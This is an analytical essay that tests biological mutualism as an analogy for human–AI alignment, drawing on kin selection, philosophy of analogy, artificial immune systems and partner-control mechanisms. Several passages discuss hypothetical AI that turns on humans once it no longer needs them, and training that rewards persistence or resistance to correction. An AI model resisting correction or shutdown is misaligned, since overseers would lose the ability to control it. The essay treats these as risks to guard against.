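# Biological Cooperation as an Analogy for AI Alignment: Mutualism, Mycorrhizal Networks and the Weight of Biological Metaphors

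## What is being compared, and who makes the comparison?

Fungi were already living in the tissues of early land plants some 400 million years ago, and most land plants today still trade sugar for the minerals that fungi bring them. Some writers on artificial intelligence use such cooperation between unrelated organisms as a model for AI alignment. In its simplest form, the analogy is that if a fungus and a tree can live together and both benefit, without being closely related or understanding each other, then perhaps humans and AI systems can too. The analogy relies on several terms that have a narrower meaning in evolutionary biology than in ordinary speech.

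### The terms

Fitness is an organism's expected contribution of descendants to later generations. By this measure, a sickly animal that leaves ten surviving young has done better than a healthy one that leaves none. Natural selection follows from differences in fitness. When organisms vary, pass their variations on, and leave unequal numbers of descendants, the variants that leave more become more common, without any need for foresight or goodwill.

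A mutualism is an interaction between two species in which each gains more fitness than it loses. Each partner usually gives something up. A plant, for example, uses sugar to make nectar and gets pollination in return. In parasitism, one species gains at the other's expense. Symbiosis means any close and lasting association between species, so both a tapeworm and the bacteria that help a cow digest grass are symbionts. An association can also change from one type to another. In *Strategy Diversity Stabilizes Mutualism through Investment Cycles, Phase Polymorphism, and Spatial Bubbles*, Boza, Kun and colleagues (2012) point to partnerships between ants and plants, and between fungi and roots, in which a mutualism can turn into parasitism if one side steadily cheats, meaning that it takes the benefit of the exchange while giving less than its share.

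An AI system is aligned if it acts as the people it affects would want, for reasons that hold up in new situations. This definition doesn't depend on how many descendants anyone leaves, so a relationship could be a mutualism without being anything like alignment. Chickens, for example, have done very well from their association with people if we measure by fitness, since they outnumber every other kind of bird. But few people would accept the life of a broiler hen as a model for their own future under a more powerful partner.

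### Hamilton's rule and where it stops

Help that costs the helper something is a puzzle for natural selection, which ought to weed it out. The best-known answer is kinship. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed that selection favours a helpful act when

*rb* > *c*

*Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) defines *c* as the fitness the helper loses, *b* as the fitness the recipient gains, and *r* as the relatedness between them. A gene that makes its bearer helpful loses copies when the bearer has fewer offspring, but regains some when the recipient has more, provided that the recipient is more likely than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry it.

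Suppose that an alarm call reduces the caller's expected offspring by one and saves three for whoever hears it. Between full siblings *r* is one half, so *rb* is 1.5, which exceeds the one offspring lost, and selection favours calling. Between first cousins *r* is one eighth, so *rb* is only 0.375 and selection works against the call. The benefit to a cousin would have to exceed eight offspring for selection to favour it. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane made the same calculation when he joked, as *Cooperation among Microorganisms* retells, that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins.

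The rule is hard to use because, as Allen points out, nobody can observe *b* and *c* directly when an organism's reproductive success depends on countless other events. Researchers usually fit a straight line to data on who helped and who reproduced, but to do this they must already know whether the helpful trait spread, so the fit predicts nothing new. These disputes are about how to apply the rule within a species, and applying it between species raises a more basic difficulty.

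A gene that makes a tree feed fungi is in the tree's genome, and the fungus has no copy of it to pass on. Relatedness (*r*) is therefore zero, so the left side of Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, is zero however large the benefit, and the rule excludes any help that has a real cost to the tree. Boza and colleagues write that between species, kin selection "cannot play a role". *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the rule's most general mathematical form still holds when *r* is zero, but it then implies only that *c* must be negative, meaning that the helper must itself gain on balance. This is true of every lasting mutualism, but it doesn't explain how the benefit returns to the helper rather than going to a neighbour that gave nothing.

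Darwin suggested that a single proven case of altruism between species would annihilate his theory of natural selection. Wyatt, West and Gardner (2013), in *Can natural selection favour altruism between species?*, tested the idea with a model of two species spread out in space. They found that selection can favour indiscriminate help to the other species, but that one can always interpret the result as altruism within the helper's own species. They concluded that Darwin was right about traits that benefit another species exclusively. Kinship can therefore matter even when help passes between species. Frank (1994), in *Genetics of mutualism*, describes a family of models in which the relatedness that counts is between the original giver and whoever receives the partner species' return favours. A plant that feeds ants might gain in this way if the ants then guarded its seedlings.

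Kinship is the most general explanation biologists have for why an organism helps another at some loss to itself, but humans and AI systems share no genes. Any lessons from biology for AI therefore have to come from mechanisms that give the helper something in return.

### From Butler to artificial life

The comparison is older than computers. In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species* appeared, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, wrote it under the name "Cellarius". He proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life, that their usefulness to people drove their evolution as natural selection drove that of animals, and that they would in time become our superiors. He thought they would treat us kindly, as people treat their horses and dogs, because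 they would need us just as we need those animals. People would feed the machines, repair them and, above all, build their young.

Writers who quote this passage often leave out the rest. Butler thought the machines would depend on us only until they could reproduce by themselves, and he expected people to work eagerly towards giving them that ability. He ends his letter by demanding that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them". It is hard to judge how much of this he meant, since he also claims in the letter that meat-eating has made farm animals happier. Even if he was being ironic, his argument still stands, because it bases the machines' kindness on a dependence that people themselves will end.

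Nearly a century later, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider used a real case, the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, to open *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect, whose larva feeds inside the fig's ovary, cannot eat without the tree. Licklider wanted people and computers to be coupled as tightly. He distinguished this from the "mechanically extended man", whose tools only extend his arm or eye, and from automated systems in which the remaining human operators do the jobs nobody had managed to automate.

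Licklider's evidence that such a partnership would be useful came from a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding figures, converting them and plotting graphs. He thought computers could do that part, while people would set the goals and judge the results, "at least in the early years". He conceded that machines would probably come to dominate thinking, and treated symbiosis as an interim stage that might last 15 years, though he allowed that it could be 10 or 500.

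Licklider borrowed only part of the biology of the fig tree and its insect partner. He used "symbiosis" to mean a cooperative partnership, whereas biologists also apply the word to parasitism, and his computers gain nothing comparable to the insect's food or offspring. He took from biology the idea of two unlike partners with complementary abilities, but no mechanism. He didn't need one, because computers in 1960 had no interests that could conflict with those of their human partners.

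The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1991) dropped that assumption. In *Artificial Life*, they predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would create organisms able to reproduce and evolve. The first of these organisms would depend on humans, much like computer viruses, an early and imperfect example that evolved mainly through the programmers who rewrote them. In the next stage, which Farmer and Belin called symbiotic, one species redesigns another's genome to benefit both, much as engineers revise the blueprints of cars. But the product could gain control of its own blueprint, and the result would be "self-modifying, autonomous tools". Farmer and Belin thought that such creatures might compete with humans, and they urged people to shape them while there was still a chance.

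In all three texts, good relations depend on the machines' need for people, and all three allow for a time when that need is gone. Lo and Zhao (2026) start from Butler's remark about kindness in a new formal treatment, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, and find a problem even while the need lasts. If helping humans makes humanity more prosperous, every AI lineage (a family of systems that inherit weights, training methods or behaviour from earlier ones) may share the gain, including those that never helped. A lineage may therefore need people yet gain no advantage by being good to them.

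### Forecast, design and picture

Present-day writers use the comparison for at least three purposes, and they do not always separate them.

Some writers use the analogy to forecast. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people debate AI risk and other topics, argues that cooperation is a "convergent attractor", a state towards which complex adaptive systems tend to move. Its main example is the body. Drawing on the biologist Michael Levin, it describes cells and tissues as agents that pursue goals together, and cancer as what happens when a cell loses touch with the whole and goes back to serving only itself. It argues that a superintelligent machine that turned the world into paperclips, the stock example in arguments about AI risk, would be the same sort of breakdown and equally exceptional. The essay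 insists that this is not a metaphor.

The body is an unfortunate choice of case. Almost all of a body's cells descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes, so relatedness among them is close to 1. A liver cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the egg or sperm cells pass on the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, cooperation is therefore easiest among the cells of a body, while humans and AI systems are at the opposite end of the relatedness scale.

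*Attractor Basins* also argues that language models learn from human writing and so absorb human values along with it. If that is right, it is a reason to expect alignment that does not depend on the analogy with mutualism. The essay is right to name results that would count against its position, such as experiments in which more intelligent systems defect against one another more often.

Other forecasts are based on counting the ways species treat each other. People could exterminate bees but look after them because crops need pollinating. Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among gelada monkeys and mostly leave the monkeys' young alone. Most pairs of species avoid or ignore each other. On this reasoning, an advanced AI with goals unlike ours would probably trade with us, keep its distance or ignore us, since conflict is rare and uses up resources. But an AI that ignored us could still harm us,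 just as people have cleared forests without any hostility to the animals living there. And bees are safe only while nothing else pollinates crops more cheaply. Similarly, an AI would have a reason to cooperate while it still needed human help, as Butler had already concluded.

Designers rely less on nature. Civic AI's *Pack 6*, part of a set of proposals for AI systems that serve particular communities, uses "symbiosis" in the full biological sense, which includes parasitism, and asks what would keep a relationship mutualistic. Its model for a good system is the Shinto kami, a spirit that tends one river or grove and does not try to conquer the forest. According to the text, an AI has no such nature, so people have to build in limits: caps on computing power, a date for review or shutdown, a ban on widening the system's scope without fresh consent, and a plan for handing its duties to a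 successor.

Civic AI warns that a system can become dangerous by succeeding, because people come to depend on a useful system and their dependence gives it leverage. Its test is therefore whether the community could still leave in practice, not merely whether it has the right to. This concern about humans depending on machines reverses Butler's, who was reassured that machines depended on humans. Civic AI also concedes that caps and timers limit a system only while it runs. If training rewards persistence or resistance to correction, those limits come too late, and people have to intervene earlier, when they choose the feedback that shapes the system. The proposal requires that people can reproduce in software and institutions the conditions that prevent cheating in mutualisms, but it doesn't require cooperation to be common in nature.

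The last use of the analogy is as a picture that widens the range of futures people can imagine. Much of the debate is about who will be the master and who will be the tool. In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, Degroot (2026) asks what humans and intelligent machines might owe each other. He sees echoes of imperialism and colonialism in the way people exploit increasingly capable systems, and he would like alignment to help machines understand what they are rather than enslave them. He hopes for a world that humanity shares with other and possibly more capable minds. He presents this as a possibility worth aiming at and does not claim that evolution tends towards it. Mutualism serves the same purpose when a writer cites it only to show that two very different parties can both gain without either owning the other.

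A picture of this kind needs only one genuine mutualism to support it, and biology has thousands. A design requires knowing which conditions make mutualism work and whether they can exist between people and machines. A forecast requires that those conditions arise and last without anyone arranging them. Which of these uses the biology supports depends first on when a likeness between two cases counts as evidence.

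## When is an analogy evidence, and when is it only an illustration?

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that it was "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures inhabited other planets, since these planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives his argument as an example of a common form. A source we know well (here Earth) shares some features with a target we want to learn about (say Mars). The source has a further feature, so the target probably has that feature too, or one like it.

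The same form appears in the forecast that humans and AI will get along because fungi and trees do. The shared features are that the two parties are unrelated and have different abilities, and the further feature is that both benefit from living together.

A conclusion drawn by analogy never follows with certainty, and it is hard to say when an analogy supports its conclusion at all. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion, unless we know it to be irrelevant. But counting similarities and subtracting differences achieves little, as an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments: everything has the relation to itself, if A has it to B then B has it to A, and if A has it to B and B has it to C then A has it to C. Swans of the same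 colour gather in groups, but nobody would infer from these shared rules that congruent line segments do too.

A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is frozen, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars is the better candidate even though it is less like Antarctica. This judgment requires knowing how cold affects living things, which no measure of overall similarity includes.

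### Likenesses and causes

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse, writing in the 1960s, proposed setting out an analogy in two columns. Reid's argument then looks like this:

| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
| turns on an axis | turns on an axis |
| supports life | may support life |

Hesse calls the relations across a row, which are the likenesses between the two cases, horizontal. She calls the relations down a column, which connect the features of a single case, vertical. She required that the vertical relations in the source be causal and that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. She also rejected an analogy if the target lacked something essential to the causal relations in the source. Reid's argument is weak on this view because he doesn't explain how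 a moon or a daily rotation helps a planet support life. Most of his likenesses are true, but they do little to explain the feature he wants to carry over.

Hesse was suspicious of analogies that have only vertical relations in common. Nappo (2021) quotes her on the old political argument that a citizen stands to the state as a son stands to his father. A state has no resemblance to a father that one could point out before making the argument. The likeness consists entirely of relations such as "protector of" and "obedient to", which the person making the argument supplies. The word "symbiosis" can introduce the same problem. A writer who calls an AI system and its users symbionts, meaning that they benefit each other, has already assumed the relationship that the analogy was meant to support.

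Hesse's demand for a known cause is too strict as it stands. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its colour, crooked path, sulphurous smell and power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory fluid, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between this property and the other twelve. He ended his list with the words "Let the experiment be made." He was using the analogy only to justify a trial, and it was good enough for that.

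The philosopher Paul Bartha, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, loosens the requirement. The source must have a clear causal, statistical or mathematical connection between the shared features and the further one, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. A critical disanalogy, meaning a difference that removes something the connection depends on, rules this out. Other differences do not weaken the analogy. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To check whether any difference between rectangles and boxes is critical, Bartha advises taking the proof for rectangles, identifying the concepts and assumptions it uses, and asking whether any of them has no counterpart in three dimensions.

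In *Analogy*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2011) goes further, arguing that only facts about the particular case, never the form of the argument, can justify the conclusion. When Galileo turned his telescope on the moon, he saw points of light on the dark side, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. On Earth the rising sun lights up mountain tops before it reaches the valleys, so he concluded that the moon had mountains, and he estimated their height. His inference rests on the fact that sunlight casts shadows in the same way in both places. Someone who doubted the conclusion would have to dispute that fact or the observation, and listing differences between the moon and Earth would not help.

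In a reply, Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that no universal schema exists but thinks Norton's account fits only some analogies. People often turn to an analogy because they don't yet know the underlying fact, as Reid did not know what life requires. Norton maintains that whether the world is "hospitable" to an inference is a factual matter, regardless of what the person making the inference knows. The disagreement affects how much one must know before taking an analogy seriously, but has less effect on what one should investigate next. For both philosophers, that is the connection in the source and whether it can hold in the target.

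### A test in three steps

These ideas suggest a practical test for any claim about AI based on biology. We identify the mechanism that produces the result in the source, list the causal conditions it needs to work, and check whether each one holds in the target. By Norton's argument, this check is necessary because further study of the source, however careful, cannot show what the target is like.

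In drug research, one analogy led to a correct prediction. In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as remedies for muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, as morphine does. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did.

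The mechanism is now well understood. Morphine and meperidine attach to receptors on nerve cells, which dampens pain signals and, in mice, stiffens the tail. An effect in mice predicts pain relief in people only if people have the same receptors, the receptors do the same job, and the drug reaches them at a dose people can tolerate. All three conditions hold. Mice and humans inherited these receptors from a common ancestor. Shared ancestry is a general reason to expect results to carry over between mammals, but it is missing between organisms and software.

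Nobody could have applied the test in this way in 1934, because researchers did not identify the receptors until the 1970s. Schaumann had a chemical resemblance and a characteristic sign, which were enough to justify further trials. Each trial in a new species then tested whether the connection held there too, and trials in people proved that meperidine relieves human pain.

The comparison of heat to a fluid fared worse, although it helped physicists develop the theory of how heat spreads through solids. Water moves through a pipe because the pressure is higher at one end, and heat moves along a metal bar because one end is hotter. The flow of water depends on a difference to drive it, a path, and conservation, meaning that the total amount of water stays the same. Heat meets the first two conditions, but it is not conserved. Friction produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues, and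 a steam engine turns some heat into motion.

For Hesse, this discovery made the analogy unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. The comparison with flowing water still gives the right rate of heat flow through a wall, because that rate does not depend on where the heat came from. But it would be wrong to infer that a body holds a fixed stock of heat, which must eventually run out however hard one rubs it, because that inference relies on heat being conserved. The test therefore applies to one conclusion at a time. A biological case might be good evidence that two parties can trade without understanding each other, but no evidence that the trade will last.

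The previous section's claim that cooperation is common in nature fails as evidence because it gives no mechanism to check. The comparison with the cells of a body also fails. It has a mechanism, shared descent, but that mechanism depends mainly on relatedness, and people and AI systems aren't related. Butler's 1863 argument was better because he named a mechanism, the machines' need for people, and saw that its main condition would stop holding.

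### Suggesting a hypothesis and supporting it

An analogy that fails the test may still be useful. Darwin thought that the breeding of farm animals and plants made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and he gave this as a reason for trying the idea out. He then asked whether natural selection explained a large number of facts, and those facts persuaded other biologists. Philosophers note that "plausible" in such cases can mean either that a hypothesis has a certain probability or only that it deserves investigation ahead of the countless other ideas that nobody has ruled out.

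One way to tell whether an analogy is being used as evidence is to remove it and see whether the case still holds. If researchers have tested a hypothesis directly, they can drop the analogy that suggested it without losing any evidence. The case for natural selection would be just as strong today if Darwin had never compared it to pigeon breeding. If the case fails without the analogy, the analogy was being used as evidence and has to pass the test for evidence.

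Even an analogy that only suggests where to look can mislead researchers. Nineteenth-century physicists studying the light that atoms give off thought of the atom as a kind of tuning fork, so they searched the spectrum for groups of lines spaced like musical overtones. Quantum theory later explained the lines in an entirely different way. An analogy may also become so entrenched that researchers start to "construct… data that conform to it", as one historian quoted by the encyclopedia puts it. Citation errors in research on cooperating forests show that this danger is more than theoretical.

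### Immune systems for computers

Computer scientists have borrowed from biology for decades, and they can usually measure whether the borrowing worked. One of the most ambitious attempts was to copy the immune system, which can deal with germs the body has never met. Programs that detect intrusions into computer networks often miss new attacks because they work by recognising known ones.

Immunologists had an attractive explanation of how the immune system distinguishes the body's own proteins from foreign ones. The body makes T cells with randomly assembled receptors and exposes them in the thymus, a gland in the chest, to fragments of its own proteins. Cells that react to these fragments die, so the survivors should react only to something foreign. In 1994 the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues turned this process, known as negative selection, into an algorithm. It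 records samples of a computer's normal activity as "self", generates random patterns, discards any that match the self, and keeps the rest as detectors. It then treats any activity that matches a detector as suspicious.

*Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (Kim, Bentley and colleagues, 2008) describes a first trial in which 125 detectors had a 100 per cent detection rate on a small file infected with a virus. A later system, LISYS, monitored 50 machines on a local network and showed promising results against seven intrusions.

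Negative selection ran into trouble with richer data. In Kim and Bentley's *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, each network connection was a string of 33 fields, including its duration and the number of packets sent. When they set the matching rule so that each detector covered a wide range of patterns, nearly every candidate matched some normal traffic, and after a day the program had not produced one valid detector. With narrower detectors, it produced 1,000 in about 20 hours. These caught less than 16 per cent of the traffic from each of four simulated attacks and raised false alarms on almost 13 per cent of normal traffic, so they could barely tell the two apart. Kim and Bentley calculated that catching 80 per cent would take about 644 million detectors and 1,429 years of computing on the same machine, even though the system was protecting only a small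 part of a network's traffic over 15 to 20 minutes.

Other researchers objected that the fault lay with Kim and Bentley's data encoding and their matching rule, which counts only agreements between neighbouring fields, rather than with negative selection itself. Kim and colleagues concede that this is a strong point. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005) were harsher in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space*. They argued that engineers had copied the principle too naively and that it was not applicable to detecting network intrusions.

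The three-step test helps to locate the problem, which is the number of detectors. According to Schröder, Wortel and Textor (2023), in *Implementing Immune Repertoire Models Using Weighted Finite State Machines*, a human body contains around 100 billion T cells, and roughly one in 100,000 of them recognises any given protein fragment, or about a million cells for each fragment. This enormous number is a causal condition of the mechanism, and a program with 1,000 detectors does not meet it. Schröder and colleagues think this problem of scale may partly explain why the field declined in the 2000s. Programs can now generate billions of detectors in seconds by storing them in compressed form.

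Schröder and colleagues prove that, under the usual matching rules, negative selection that keeps every possible detector that matches no normal activity is equivalent to its opposite, which keeps the detectors that do match normal activity. Suppose that exactly 100 possible detectors match any given string. If 30 of the detectors that match a new string match nothing normal, the other 70 must each match some sample of normal activity. Counting the 30 as a measure of strangeness ranks strings in the same order as counting the 70 as a measure of familiarity. In this case, learning what foreign activity looks like, the distinctive idea taken from the thymus, therefore adds nothing to comparing new activity with old. The equivalence fails when a program samples its detectors at random or gives them different weights.

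Newer data have also led immunologists to doubt that the thymus works quite as the original theory described. This doesn't affect the algorithm, because its performance doesn't depend on how the thymus works. An engineer can use an idea from a mistaken theory to build something that works, but a forecaster who relies on the same theory no longer has support for the prediction.

The immune analogy did lead to something durable, but by a less literal route. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) looked for a feature of a running program that could serve as its "self", staying stable in normal use and changing under attack. They chose short sequences of system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008), a retrospective, reports that sequences of only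 six calls could reveal a wide variety of attacks. It also reports that normal behaviour differs from place to place. Only 29 per cent of the sequences recorded from a printing program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also appeared when the same program ran at the University of New Mexico. So an attacker who has read the program's source code still does not know what will look normal on a particular machine, much as a germ that evades one person's immune system may not evade another's.

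The method spread to other research groups, and one company sold a product based on it. Security researchers trying to defeat it found that an attacker with detailed knowledge of the target could pad an attack with harmless calls until the whole sequence looked ordinary. Forrest and colleagues took a good question and some design principles from biology, such as slowing a suspicious program down in proportion to how oddly it behaves instead of just allowing or blocking it. The evidence that the method worked came from recordings of real programs.

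### Wolves, cuckoos and jazz musicians

Optimisation researchers kept borrowing from nature after the analogies had stopped producing ideas. Many practical problems, such as planning the routes of delivery vans, have too many possible solutions for a computer to check. Researchers therefore use metaheuristics, general strategies for finding a good solution in reasonable time. *Metaheuristics* (Sörensen, 2013) credits comparisons with natural processes for some of the best of these strategies.

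Simulated annealing, for example, was inspired by the slow cooling of metal or glass. A simple search accepts only changes that improve the solution, so it gets stuck when every small change makes the solution worse. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse solution, often at first and then less often as a number called "temperature" falls. Evolutionary algorithms added ways of combining two good solutions into a new one. Ant colony optimisation added a shared memory, modelled on the scent trails of ants, that records which components often appear in good solutions. A reader could delete every mention of metal, genes and ants from descriptions of these methods and still learn something new about how to search.

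Kenneth Sörensen's main example of the opposite is harmony search, which its inventors based on jazz musicians playing together. A "harmony" is a solution, a "note" is the value of one variable, and the "harmony memory" is a set of solutions. In 2010 Dennis Weyland showed that the method, restated in ordinary terms, is a special case of an evolutionary strategy published in 1973. His paper had little effect. Weyland found somewhat over 500 Google Scholar results for "harmony search", and Sörensen found almost 3,000 two years later. Sörensen and a colleague also reviewed a range of such methods for designing water networks. The longest takes almost seven pages to explain, but none outperformed a simple procedure that fits into one paragraph.

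Sörensen argues that researchers had moved from using metaphors as inspiration to using them as justification. They treated the behaviour of frogs or fireflies as a reason to believe that an algorithm was good. Weak testing made this easy, because researchers compared their methods on small problems where almost any method performs well.

The trend has continued, and in *Beyond metaphors* Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo put the number of published metaphor-based algorithms at over 500 in 2026. They report that the "grey wolf optimizer", with its alpha, beta and delta wolves, closely resembles the older particle swarm optimisation, and that "cuckoo search" is essentially a variation on earlier evolutionary methods. Dorigo introduced ant colony optimisation, so these critics are not opposed to biological inspiration as such. In *Metaphor-based metaheuristics, a call for action* (2021),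 Aranha, Camacho Villalón and colleagues appealed to journal editors to stop publishing papers of this kind. More than 90 researchers signed the appeal, but the papers continued to appear.

One criterion that Camacho-Villalón (2022) applied to cuckoo search, whether the metaphor brings in any concept that helps to solve the problem, applies directly to writing about AI. Civic AI's proposals meet it, because the caps, review dates and exit rights would remain if someone deleted the river spirits. A claim that humans and AI will "co-evolve in symbiosis" usually fails, because without the metaphor only a hope that things will go well remains. Such forecasts are also harder to expose as empty than algorithms are, because anyone can test harmony search against its rivals on a difficult problem, but nobody can yet observe how advanced AI will turn out.

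### Metaphors in AI policy

Policymakers have to act before such a trial is possible, and the comparisons they use may influence what they do. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas identifies five stages at which metaphors have an effect, starting with technological innovation. According to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025), Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five groups: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, and what its consequences may be. Comparisons with symbiosis belong in the group about how people relate to AI.

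The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* lists some rival terms for AI, including "critical strategic asset", "generally enabling technology", "our creation" and "agent". Maas regards none of these as strictly right or wrong, but he urges policymakers to choose carefully among them because the choice could shape policy. That is sensible advice about labels, since each picks out some aspect of the technology, but it is too lenient for an argument that uses a label as a premise. Even if "AI is like a symbiont" may be neither right nor wrong, the conclusion that AI will therefore not harm its host can be false.

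Courts have long experience of distinguishing analogies that count as evidence from those that only illustrate. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking from a bottle of ginger beer that contained a dead snail. The maker could have foreseen the harm, and she had no chance to inspect the contents. A court later applied the same principle to engineers whose careless repair work caused a lift to collapse. Another court refused to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had examined the crane and knew about its defects. A lift looks far more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer, but the judges ignored appearance and checked whether the injured person had been able to discover the danger, as the original case required.

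Defenders of analogy reply that this caution is impossible to follow, because people cannot think about something new without comparing it to something they know. Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) gives them some support from psychology, describing how analogy lets people quickly transfer information from a familiar domain to a new one. A Rockefeller Foundation essay on AI metaphors similarly describes how people in novel situations look for familiar precedents and use them to "tame" the new. Somebody who stopped comparing AI systems with organisms would probably compare them with tools, employees or colonial subjects instead, and each of these comparisons brings its own assumptions.

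This is a good defence of using analogies to get started, but it does not make any particular analogy true. If people can't avoid analogies, they have more reason to check them. A stronger version of the reply is that sometimes nothing but analogy is available. Archaeologists found odd marks on the necks of clay pots made by the Moche, an ancient people of Peru. Potters in Peru today use such marks to reclaim their own work from a shared kiln, so the Moche probably did the same. Nobody can ask the Moche, but this inference has an identifiable mechanism behind it, since potters who share a kiln in any century need some way of telling their pots apart.

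Researchers cannot study future AI systems directly, any more than they can the Moche, but they can put present systems in situations that meet or violate a given condition and observe what they do. Researchers did something similar with meperidine when they went from testing it in mice to testing it in dogs and people. To know which conditions to test in AI systems, they first need to know what stops the partners in a mutualism from cheating each other.

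## What stops partners in a mutualism from cheating?

Peas, beans and clover grow well in poor soil because bacteria in their roots make fertiliser for them. The bacteria, called rhizobia, live in the soil until they enter the root of a legume (a plant of the pea family), which forms a small swelling, or nodule, around them. There they fix nitrogen, converting the gas, which plants can't use, into ammonia, which plants can. In return, the plant supplies carbon compounds made by photosynthesis. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could otherwise use to grow and divide, so a strain that took the carbon without fixing nitrogen ought to leave more descendants than one that fixed it.

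A small table shows the problem. Suppose that helping costs 1 unit of fitness and that receiving help brings 3. The bacterium then gains:

| | Plant feeds the bacterium | Plant gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Bacterium fixes nitrogen** | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| **Bacterium fixes none** | 3 | 0 |

Whatever the plant does, the bacterium is 1 unit better off if it fixes no nitrogen. The same reasoning applies to the plant, so both should stop helping and end up with 0, although each could have had 2 if both had helped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The bacterium competes with other bacteria rather than with the plant. A cheating strain spreads by outbreeding the helpful strains of its own species, even if the plants grow badly as a result and every strain eventually suffers.

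Biologists use words such as "cheat" and "choose" to describe effects on fitness, without implying that a bacterium or a root intends anything. This rules out some of the solutions that people use. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two people can play tit for tat, in which each begins by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* repeats Frank's objection that tit for tat cannot explain symbiosis between species, because it requires memory of past encounters and recognition of individuals, and it fails when partners mix. Biologists have proposed four other ways that helping a partner can benefit the helper, each only under particular conditions.

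### By-products and shared fortunes

In the simplest case, a partner has nothing to gain by cheating. Cattle egrets catch the insects that grazing cattle stir up, and the cattle would walk through the grass anyway, so helping the birds takes no extra effort. This is a by-product benefit, and it lasts as long as the act benefits the actor whatever the other party does. The recipient has no influence over how much help it gets. If the cattle did better by standing still, the egrets could not induce them to walk.

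Helping a partner uses up an organism's resources, but the organism can still benefit overall if the partner's good health helps it later. Partner fidelity is a repeated or inherited association in which this happens. A bacterium that spends its life in one host and feeds it well gets a larger and healthier host to live in. The symbiont's success is most closely tied to the host's when symbionts pass from parent to offspring, because the host's descendants will house the symbiont's descendants.

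A long association is not enough if other symbionts share the host. In *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, a mathematical model, the return to a symbiont is proportional to

*x*[*Rb* + (1 − *R*)*b̄*]

Here *b* is the help the symbiont itself gives, *b̄* is the average help symbionts give (which the host may be able to raise by controlling them), and *x* is how strongly that help benefits the host. *R* is relatedness among the symbionts. Relatedness between a plant and a bacterium is 0, but among the bacteria in one plant it can be anything from 0 to 1.

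If a single clone fills the host, *R* is 1 and the clone's return depends entirely on its own help. If ten unrelated strains share the host equally, *R* is one tenth, and nine tenths of each strain's return doesn't depend on whether it helps. Suppose again that a strain loses 1 by helping and that the healthier host gives back 3 in total to its residents. A strain living alone receives all 3, so it gains by helping. One of ten strains receives only 0.3 from its own help, so it does better by giving nothing. A strain would gain by helping only if it made up more than a third of the residents.

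Theorists disagree about whether this mechanism is enough by itself. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, published in 2025, models trade between a plant and a root fungus. In the model, feedback between the partners' fitness could keep the mutualism stable with no other safeguard, contrary to earlier claims that mutual benefit is not enough. In some conditions, any change in the exchange that harmed the plant also harmed the fungus. But the feedback is between one plant and one fungus, the arrangement most favourable to fidelity. A legume usually houses several strains of rhizobia picked up from the soil, so it needs some other protection.

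### Choosing partners in a market

Small cleaner fish eat parasites off the skin of larger fish. Some cleaners also bite healthy tissue, and *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* describes how their clients recognise and avoid them. This is partner choice, which means directing interaction or resources to the partners that give more. In the payoff table, a cheating cleaner that no client visits gets nothing instead of 3, while an honest one still gets 2.

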